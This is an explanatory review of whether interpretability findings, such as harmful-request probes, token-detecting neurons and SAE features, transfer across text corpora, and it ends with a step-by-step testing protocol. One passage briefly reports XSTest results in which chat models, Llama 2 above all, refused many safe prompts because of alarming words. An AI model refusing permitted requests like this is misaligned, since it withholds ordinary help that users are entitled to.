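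Simple word counts can also tell the corpora apart. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how many times more common each word or short phrase is in one group than in the other and multiply these ratios. The classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate within a pair of corpora, and mostly above 95%. Their accuracy shows that the clues exist, but not that the probes use them, as with the label-revealing words in inference corpora.

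To find out what the probes use, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned requests. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and the relevant harmful corpus.

| Model | Corpus | Original (harmful) | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
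|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The cleaned requests count as harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe classified 75.6% of them as harmful. A probe that detected harm should do well on these requests, although the paper says at one point that it should do much worse. With two more harmful corpora, and with Dolly as an alternative to Alpaca, accuracy on cleaned requests ranged from 8% to 37%, so the probes wrongly classified 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

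The harmful words still made some difference. In the table, the probes classified about 99% of the original requests as harmful, compared with 64% to 79% of the cleaned ones. Some of the cleaned requests were somewhat odd because GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. One example in those instructions replaced "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

Paraphrasing the harmless requests changed their form but not their content, so the recovery in accuracy suggests that form had caused most of the false alarms. But a probe that classifies any unfamiliar text as harmless would also do well on the paraphrases, and the results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that many of these probes tend to do this. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would have been a useful control, because probes that still flagged them would have to be responding to content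 as well as form.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

The probes also did badly on harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?". Others mention violence in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, or against a safe target, such as gutting a fish. The probes classified 40% to 80% of the 250 prompts as harmful, and Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes had learned trigger words as well as sentence patterns.

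XSTest was designed for chat models, which can make the same mistake. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, compared with 6.4% for the GPT-4 of the time. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. A probe's false alarm can therefore originate in the model. If the model itself treats a Minecraft weapon as dangerous, a probe that flags the question may be reflecting the model accurately.

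It is also unclear how much of the 40% to 80% was due to the alarming words, because every XSTest prompt is a question. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would flag many of them even without words like "kill" or "weapon". XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Comparing a probe's scores on the two sets would control for the question form, but Wang and colleagues used only the safe set.

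### Questions against instructions

Probes for harmful requests may fail on new text because of their training data rather than what the model represents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025 when they trained probes on HarmBench and Alpaca. One of the SAE features that best separated the two corpora seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful requests in HarmBench were all instructions.

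In Wang and colleagues' main test, the probe probably linked questions, rather than instructions, with harm, because the harmful examples in ForbiddenQuestions are questions while the harmless ones in Alpaca are mostly instructions. Such a probe would miss the instructions in HarmBench and flag the questions in XSTest.

This could happen even if the model represents harm perfectly well. Suppose the activations have one direction for harm and another, at right angles, for question form. Let h be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let q be 1 for questions and −1 for instructions. Write H and Q for how strongly the model represents each property. If every harmful training request is a question and every harmless one an instruction, the boundary with the widest gap gives a score proportional to

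H²h + Q²q

With H = 1 and Q = 1.5, a harmful instruction scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe misses it. A harmless question scores 1.25, so the probe wrongly flags it. Adding harmful instructions and harmless questions to the training data would fix this, because ignoring question form would then give the widest gap between harmful and harmless requests.

Real datasets are less neatly divided. Alpaca contains harmless questions, which should have made the probes less likely to learn the rule "questions are harmful", and the probes flagged at most 21% of Dolly, which also contains questions. The probes may have learned narrower patterns of phrasing, which would fit the results with cleaned requests equally well.

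Wang and colleagues consider reliance on surface patterns inherent to probing. Their experiments can't establish this, because they varied the model, the layer and the type of classifier but always trained on one harmful and one harmless corpus. They also found that three models, when asked directly whether a request was harmful, were right on 96.5% to 100% of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This doesn't prove that the answer is already present at the last token of an ordinary request, since a model may compute the answer only when asked.

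### Probes that transferred

After finding the question marks, Smith and colleagues removed the formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. They also varied the training data by adding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless without changing their text, for example by asking the model only to count the words. Harmful wording then appeared under both labels, so a probe could no longer rely on it.

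The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, including AdvBench, an internal chat corpus, and harmless prompts that models often refuse. The test set also included new jailbreaks and new ways of making a request harmless. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on this test set, compared with 1.0 on text from its training corpora.

This is good evidence that a probe on activations can detect harmful intent in new text. But it comes from only one model, and AdvBench is an easier test for a probe trained on HarmBench than for one trained on ForbiddenQuestions, because AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of instructions. An AUC of 0.999 also doesn't guarantee high accuracy at the threshold chosen in training. Smith and colleagues say that without the cleaning, their probes would presumably have learned the accidental differences and transferred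 less well.

The researchers had expected probes built on a few SAE features to transfer better, because such probes are less able to pick up accidental patterns. But the best single feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new text. This is partly because the SAE loses information. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on held-out examples from the same corpora, but by 0.048 on the new text.

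Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes for 113 classification tasks and, for eight of these, tested the probes on a different kind of text, such as text in another language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Linear probes generally transferred better than SAE probes.

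One task was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight features in this probe by how relevant their labels sounded. The feature it ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had an AUC of 0.65 in French, slightly higher than the living-room feature.

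Linear probes pick up accidental patterns too. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, it was most active on punctuation. In that corpus, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe that uses only the last token is especially vulnerable to such differences.

Transfer was less consistent for the linear probes that Heindrich and colleagues trained to recognise answerable questions. The probes' results varied widely on other corpora.

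### Training on many corpora

More varied training data helps but doesn't always solve the problem. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 corpora, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and attempts to hijack an AI agent through text it processes. He left out one corpus at a time, trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 when every corpus contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 on corpora left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five corpora that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so the gap was not just a result of corpora that contain only one label.

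Another classifier could identify a prompt's source corpus from SAE features 96.6% of the time, but *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the corpus-specific features Fomin identified did not cause the gap. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close it.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it is applied to. When HarmBench was left out of training, accuracy on it was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the final token before the model's reply. The order was reversed for a corpus of email attacks, with 71% at the end of the user's message and 29% just before the reply.

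David and Fomin improved transfer by adding an instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the message, and placing the probe at the end of that instruction. On corpora left out of training, this raised the average AUC (on a scale of 100) by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model that already did well. For Llama, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

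The model and the training corpora stayed the same, so some of the weak transfer must have come from how the probe used the model. But the gain was almost as large when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

### New combinations of known concepts

A linear probe can also fail on a new combination of concepts, even if each concept appeared in training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trace this to superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions. The concepts' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere.

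For example, suppose that harm, question form and role-play have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and that each has a strength between 0 and 1. The training texts combine harm with question form, or question form with role-play, but never harm with role-play. A probe at right angles to the question direction ignores question form and computes, after scaling,

score = harm − role-play

Suppose a request counts as harmful when harm is above 0.5, and the probe flags a request when its score is above 0.5. The probe then classifies every training text correctly, because role-play is always 0 when harm is present. But a request with harm 0.9 and role-play 0.8 scores only 0.1, so the probe misses it. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the harmful requests that involve role-play.

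A method that first works out which two concepts are present could still recover their strengths exactly, because each pair fills its own third of the plane. Sparse coding does something similar by searching for a small set of concepts that explains each activation vector, whereas an SAE applies the same encoder to every input.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with some combinations of concepts held back from training. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right on about 83% of the new combinations. Sparse coding was right on 92% with learned directions and 97% when given the true directions. With many more concepts, sparse coding failed to learn the directions and did worse than the linear probes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

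A linear method needs more dimensions than a non-linear one to recover the concepts present in a model. If 100 out of a million concepts are present at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. These figures are rough because they leave out unknown constants, and they apply to recovering all the concepts, so a probe for one concept may need far fewer dimensions.

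No such test exists yet on real text, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts. On ordinary held-out text, the methods had similar accuracy. With Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy over eight classification tasks was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. It is therefore unclear how much this problem contributes to the failures on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues tested their probe on harmful requests combined with jailbreaks that were not in its training data, and its ranking was still almost perfect.

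## Word rules that do hold across corpora

Some parts of a language model follow individual tokens. Even in the BERT study, 1.9% of neuron–token pairs were monotonic in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. The best candidates for word rules that hold across corpora are neurons in early layers that detect a token, neurons in late layers that promote one, and certain SAE features. Researchers have rarely tested any of these on several kinds of text separately, so the evidence for them comes partly from how they work.

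### Neurons that detect a token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for token detectors in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, maths problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. A neuron counted as a detector of a group of one to five tokens if it passed a test in both directions:

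- It was active on at least 95% of the occurrences of each token in the group.
- The group accounted for at least 95% of the occasions on which the neuron was active.

The largest model had 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers, a small minority given that each layer has over 35,000 neurons. Most groups consisted of variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Each layer covered mostly tokens that earlier layers had not, so the layers covered over 10,000 tokens altogether, though each covered at most about 1,500. Larger models also had more neurons that specialised in sequences of two or three tokens.

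The text was varied, but Voita and colleagues pooled it instead of scoring each source separately. A threshold of 95% still guarantees something about each source. If a source supplies a share w of a token's occurrences, the neuron must be active on at least

1 − 0.05/w

of the occurrences there. For a token that is equally common in all five sources, this is 75%. For a source that supplies 5% of the occurrences or less, there is no guarantee, and the neuron could ignore the token there completely. The "charge" unit would fail the test on any pool with a fair amount of physics in it.

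Over 80% of the detectors also make the model less likely to output the tokens they detect. A neuron for "weather", for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. This makes sense because the model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one.

### Neurons that promote a token

Neo and colleagues argued that neurons that promote one next token should escape the BERT problem. They chose these neurons by their weights. Each neuron's score was

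s = max_t (w_out · e_t)

where w_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's activations when it is active, and e_t is the embedding of token t. They took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. No text enters this calculation, so the choice of corpus can't affect which token a neuron is matched with.

When such a neuron has activation a, it raises the score of token t by roughly a(w_out · e_t), if later layers don't interfere. The trained weights fix the dot product w_out · e_t, so the word rule "this neuron promotes 'number'" should hold on any corpus, at least for the neuron's direct effect.

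The contexts that activate a next-token neuron are harder to describe. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when particular attention heads, which move information between positions, activate such a neuron. They then tested the descriptions on new prompts from a separate part of the Pile. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would score about 0.5. All the prompts strongly activated the neuron, and Neo and colleagues concede that such prompts could all come from one kind of text.

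### How much the current token predicts

SAE features follow tokens partly because the activations they reconstruct also follow tokens. For 38,000 prompts, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activation vector at the last token with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own at the same layer. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest vector belonged to the last token itself or a near-identical variant. This held at every layer, even in Gemma 2B, where the closest match could have been any of 256,000 tokens. But in some layers, the activations at up to 80% of positions may be closer to a different token's vector.

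They also gave the model only the last few tokens of a text. In GPT-2 small, three tokens were generally enough to closely approximate the vector from the full text in every layer. In layer 8, 76% of the features in the widely used SAEs they studied could each be activated by a single token. A minority of the layer's features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

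Dooms and Wilhelm blame the SAE's training text for the number of token features. Some short sequences are over a million times more common than others, so an SAE gains a lot by memorising them. The most common tokens get a feature each, while rarer ones share. Their remedy is to store the token's part in a lookup table, which changes the decoder to

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec + T(t)

Here T(t) is a learned vector for the current token t, initialized to the vector that t produces alone. The features then only have to account for what context adds. In GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features, and reached the same quality 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token alone.

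The table helped less in deeper layers of Pythia 1.4B. The figures measure how much the model's prediction error rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | With the table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

These SAEs had little training, so the exact numbers may change with more. All the SAEs were trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and there are no separate results for other kinds of text. A lookup table that helps on web pages should help on other text if tokens affect the model's activations in the same way there, but this has not been tested.

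### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much narrower definition of a token feature. They looked at the 20 top activating tokens of each feature and computed two numbers:

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

lexical purity = share of the 20 places taken by the most frequent word

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. "Follow" and "follow" count as the same word for purity. If the highest activation is 10, the next is 6, and one word fills 14 of the 20 places, the gap ratio is 0.4 and the purity is 0.7. A single-token feature needs a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a token that begins a word.

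Only 364 features in GPT-2 small qualified, or about 0.1% of those in all 12 layers. (The paper's figure of 1.48% divides by the number of features in one layer.) This share is far below Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35% to 45% for the same SAEs, mostly because the definitions differ. Without the requirement about the start of a word, the count rises to 4,227. The gap ratio also excludes some good token detectors, such as a feature equally active on "Follow" and "follow", which has a gap of zero.

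Of the 364 features, 331 were in layer 0, 17 in layer 1 and at most four in any later layer. In these SAEs, layer 0 is the model's input before any attention. Its vector contains only the token and its position, so a word rule can hardly fail there.

In Gemma 2 2B, the counts were much more even, with 82 features in layer 0, 157 in layer 2 and 51 in layer 19. But Cho and colleagues found these features with a different method, which compares each feature's decoder direction with the token embeddings and keeps only features in the top 1% of their layer by gap ratio. This cutoff limits each layer to about 164 features, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such features are.

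Neither method checks whether the word activates the feature in every context. For example, one SAE's supposed single-token feature for "al" has the label "et al. citation abbreviation", so it might well be inactive on "al" in an Arabic name.

### What happens when the feature is removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and measured the change in the logit of the feature's word, which is the model's raw score for that word as the next token. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activation. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the word's own feature lowered its logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did.

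| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Word's rank barely changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
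| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of the median effects are tiny. On its own, a fall of 0.002 lowers a word's odds by 0.2%, while the fall of 0.374 in Llama lowers them by 31%.

The test is also a strange one for a word-detecting feature, because it measures how strongly the model predicts that the word will immediately repeat, and words seldom do. A fall in the logit shows that the feature's direction points towards the word in the output, not that the model needs the feature to interpret the word. Some of the effect arises because the researchers chose features whose directions were close to the word's embedding. In layer 1 of Llama, removing the other features closest to the embedding lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features. Still, the single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine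 such comparisons.

The last column of the table shows how often the word's rank, read directly from the same layer's activations, stayed within twice its earlier value. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, because the rest of the vector still identifies the word. But Llama also had by far the largest median effect on the final output. LlamaScope was used only on the two Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models. The two families on Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, but those on Gemma 3 1B did not.

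The effect of a word's feature can differ a lot between SAEs for the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the "al" feature lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The two SAE families agreed on how many later layers a feature affects for 93% of code and maths tokens, such as "operatorname", but for only 29% of function words. Code and maths tokens have few uses, so there may be fewer ways for an SAE to represent them.

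All the removal experiments used OpenWebText, so they can't show whether a feature has the same role in other text.

### What depth does to a token

Word rules become less reliable in deeper layers because each layer mixes information from other positions into a token's vector. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention weights to study how models relate words like "Labradoodle" and "dog", which only works if the vector at the position of "dog" still represents "dog". But by the middle layers, the vectors had moved well away from their tokens' original embeddings. The attention patterns still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings, so sensible-looking patterns were not evidence that the vectors represented words.

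A vector can move away from its original embedding and still identify its token. If every vector for "dog" has moved in a similar way by a given layer, a probe trained on that layer can still recognise the word. Dooms and Wilhelm's comparison allows for this because it uses the vectors that tokens produce on their own at the same layer.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to each vector. After the first layer, the median contribution of a position's own token had already fallen to 30.6%. That token was still the largest single contributor for every position in the first three layers, for 82% of positions in the sixth layer and for 70% in the last two. The token could often be recovered even where another token had contributed more.

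Some tokens become hard to identify from a model's activations much earlier. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on the Pile to recover the current and previous tokens from the activations of two Llama models, and tested them on short factual prompts and on Wikipedia. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to replace both words with a representation of the film series.

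Other tokens in the same texts did not show this drop, so it can't just be a failure of the probes on new text. The drop is one of the few results here that the researchers checked on separate corpora. It also means that depth alone is a poor guide. A rule about a fragment such as "astern", the last token of "northeastern" in Llama 2, may fail within a few layers, and that failure will matter more in a corpus full of names and technical terms.

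### Conditions to check on a new unit

A token's mean activation is sure to carry over if the unit ignores context or if both corpora use the token in the same contexts. For a new unit, this suggests checking the following:

- The unit is active on at least 95% of the token's occurrences, and the token accounts for at least 95% of the unit's activity, in each corpus separately.
- The activation stays about the same when the text before the token changes or disappears. If it doesn't, the rule can still hold for a token with one main use, such as "operatorname", but only in corpora that keep that use.
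- The token is a whole word, or the rule gives the full sequence of tokens.
- A probe trained at the unit's layer can still recover the current token from the activations, on both corpora.

A rule about which token a unit promotes needs a different check. The unit's output weights should favour that token, and removing the unit should lower the token's score in each corpus. Passing this check does not show which words activate the unit.

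## How to test whether a finding holds on new text

Most interpretability findings are less precise than a rule about one token, so they need a longer test. The test below has eight steps, each of which catches only some errors. All of them use the same invented example, in which a researcher studied a neuron on financial news and labelled it "finance" because its top five words were "bond", "yield", "stock", "share" and "interest".

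### 1. Write down the claim

The claim should name the unit, what the unit responds to and the range of text covered. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist with an entry for where a finding applies "(and not beyond)". One sample answer is limited to GPT-2 small and English subject–verb agreement, which excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks.

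The label "finance" could mean that the neuron is active on these five words or on any word with a financial meaning. It might also hold only in financial news. If the researcher writes down a specific claim before testing, such as "In any English text, the neuron is active on these five words and on little else," she can't switch to a weaker one when the results disappoint.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as saying more than the method supports. One common pattern was to generalise from a single kind of text. "Half" is a rough figure because language models did much of the rating, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% across seven of them. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, not unreliable results.

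### 2. Freeze the rule

Next, before looking at any test text, the researcher turns the claim into a rule that a program can apply. This requires deciding whether "bonds" counts as "bond", and how high the neuron's activation must be to count as active. In the example, plurals count, and the threshold for every corpus is a tenth of the neuron's highest activation on the original news articles.

Freezing the rule stops the researcher from adding "dividend" after seeing that the neuron responds to it, but it doesn't fix a bad list. If the five words came from a single long article, the frozen rule reflects a coincidence in that article.

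### 3. Score the rule on several unseen corpora

The test should include unseen text from the original source and text from at least two other sources. These should differ in subject and in the circumstances in which people wrote them. The researcher chooses chemistry papers, which often mention chemical bonds and reaction yields, and a cooking forum, where "stock" usually means broth. She runs the model on a million tokens of each.

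| | Financial news | Chemistry papers | Cooking forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the five words | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Occurrences with the neuron active | 7,200 | 50 | 50 |
| All tokens with the neuron active | 12,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Precision | 90% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 12.5% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

She then repeats the search for top words on separate samples of the other two corpora. The chemistry papers give "cost", "price", "funding", "grant" and "fee", and the cooking forum gives "price", "cost", "budget", "cheap" and "coupon". Testing all three lists on all three corpora gives nine F1 scores:

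| List found on | Tested on financial news | Tested on chemistry papers | Tested on cooking forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chemistry papers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cooking forum | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Most papers report only scores like the 0.72, where the word list is tested on the same kind of text it came from. The other such scores, 0.60 and 0.70, show that a short word list can describe the neuron fairly well in each corpus. The original list therefore fails elsewhere because it has the wrong words for those corpora. If the chemistry list had also scored 0.02 on chemistry papers, the more likely explanation would be that no short word list fits the neuron there.

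The two lists from other corpora also transfer better than the original, probably because "price" and "cost" nearly always refer to money. Such a table exposes rules that hold in only one of the corpora, but not a problem that all three share, such as being written in edited or fluent English.

### 4. Compare with null models and word counts

A list's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random list would score. The neuron is active on 1.2% of all tokens in the financial news, so five random words with the same total frequency as the list would have a precision of about 1.2% and an F1 of 0.01. The real list does far better. It also beats chance in the chemistry papers, but there the neuron is active on just 0.04% of tokens, so the list's precision can be 25 times better than chance and still be only 1%, which means that 99% of the tokens it picks out don't activate the neuron.

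For an SAE feature, a network with random weights is a useful second null model, since its features can also get high interpretability scores.

The word-count baseline is a list of words chosen without using the neuron. Suppose the words that best distinguish the financial news from general web text are "market", "bank", "quarter", "percent" and "stock". They occur 24,000 times, and the neuron is active on 3,000 of those occurrences, mostly on "stock", which gives an F1 of 0.17. If the F1 had been close to the 0.72 for the neuron's own list, that list would have reflected the corpus more than the neuron. The equivalent baseline for a probe is a classifier trained only on word counts. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond words.

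These comparisons rule out themes that come from chance or from the subject of the corpus. They don't detect a rule that holds in only one corpus, and the researcher's list passes both comparisons on financial news.

### 5. Resample documents, not tokens

The chemistry list scored 0.60 on chemistry papers. If every token were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.64. But if all 400 active tokens come from 25 papers about the cost of industrial processes, they are probably not independent, and the researcher should draw whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score for each resample. With a design effect of 16, meaning the variance is 16 times what it would be for independent tokens, the interval is four times as wide, or about 0.44 to 0.76.

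To compare two lists, she should score both on each draw and look at the difference, because a draw that is hard for one list may also be hard for the other. The gap between 0.60 and 0.50 in the chemistry column may well be due to chance, but the original list's 0.02 is too low for chance to explain.

Resampling shows when a result depends on a few documents, but not when it depends on something all the documents share, such as coming from the same journal.

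The same check is useful for circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes instability as a core limitation of this work, because replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

### 6. Sample the whole range and report precision and recall

The researcher sorts the 12,000 active tokens in the financial news into tenths by activation. Listed words make up 95% of the top tenth but only 25% of the bottom tenth. Their share of all active tokens is 60%, which is the list's recall. If the researcher checked only the 20 highest activations, all of them might be on listed words, and the list would look perfect.

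To estimate recall, she needs a sample of active tokens from every tenth, which can reveal words missing from the list, such as "dividend". To estimate precision, she also needs a sample of the listed words, whether or not the neuron is active on them. That sample can reveal cases like the soup stock, where a listed word appears but the neuron is inactive.

Both numbers depend on the threshold from step 2, so it's worth repeating the calculation with a higher and a lower one. They also describe only the texts in the sample.

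### Scores that stay high when an explanation gets worse

Many published scores measure only one side of this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reviewed the evaluations in 19 studies. Nearly all of them compare a unit's activation on each input with whether the explanation applies to that input, but they calculate different scores from the two.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on pets. Their example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron is active on every dog. Only "pet" has both perfect recall and perfect precision.

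They turned this into two tests of the scores themselves. Each starts with the right explanation for a unit and makes it worse:

- The missing-labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that have it, so the explanation becomes too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, so the explanation becomes too broad.

A useful score should fall both times. The researchers counted how often each of 18 scores fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used real units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in every test. The table gives the results on real units for some of the scores.

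| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | No |
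| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. IoU always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on a share γ of inputs and the explanation matches it exactly. Removing half of the labels makes the explanation wrong on γ/2 of all inputs, so accuracy falls by γ/2. With γ = 0.001, that is only 0.0005. F1 falls from 1 to

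(2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

however rare the unit is. This matters especially for SAE features, which are inactive most of the time.

When a test combines top inputs with a few random ones, the random inputs seldom include a wrong extra label, a problem already seen in OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 neurons. In simulations with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the score fell in 92.8% of cases when γ was 0.1, but in only 22.6% when it was 0.01 and 2.7% when it was 0.001. They say that researchers can still oversample strong activations if the calculation corrects for it.

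Oikarinen and colleagues also took units with a known role, such as the outputs of an image classifier, and checked whether each score ranked the right explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. These units may not resemble neurons deeper inside a network. The researchers recommend the five scores that passed, but warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

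If a language model writes new texts about pets and the researcher treats all other texts as having no pets, some texts that do mention pets will be mislabeled. A test of a feature's sensitivity avoids this problem by using only the new texts, but then it can't show that an explanation is too narrow. One remedy is to measure precision on new texts and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2.

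A good score must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a score is good, and no score can measure errors on text that nobody tested. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the BERT illusion arose partly because the annotators read only top-activating sentences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the BERT study's token rules covered the full range of activation, and most of the rules from novels still failed on Wikipedia questions.

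### 7. Change the word and the meaning separately

In natural text, a word and its meaning usually change together. To separate them, the researcher takes 100 financial sentences that contain a listed word and makes three edited versions of each.

| Version | Example | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The company's stock fell" | 92 of 100 |
| New word, same meaning | "The company's equity fell" | 78 of 100 |
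| Same word, new meaning | "The chicken stock boiled" | 1 of 100 |
| Unrelated word | "The company's ladder fell" | 9 of 100 |

The neuron seems to respond to the financial meaning. In the last row, surrounding financial text alone seldom activates it, so neighbouring words such as "company" are not the main cause. Ma and colleagues tested "reasoning" features by inserting words into unrelated text. Doing the same with the listed words here would test only whether they are enough to activate the neuron.

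This step distinguishes a neuron that detects a word from one that responds to meaning, but its reliability depends on how well the edits separate the two. "Equity" isn't an exact synonym for "stock", and odd sentences may change the neuron's activation for other reasons. Making similar edits for an unrelated neuron would show how much change to expect.

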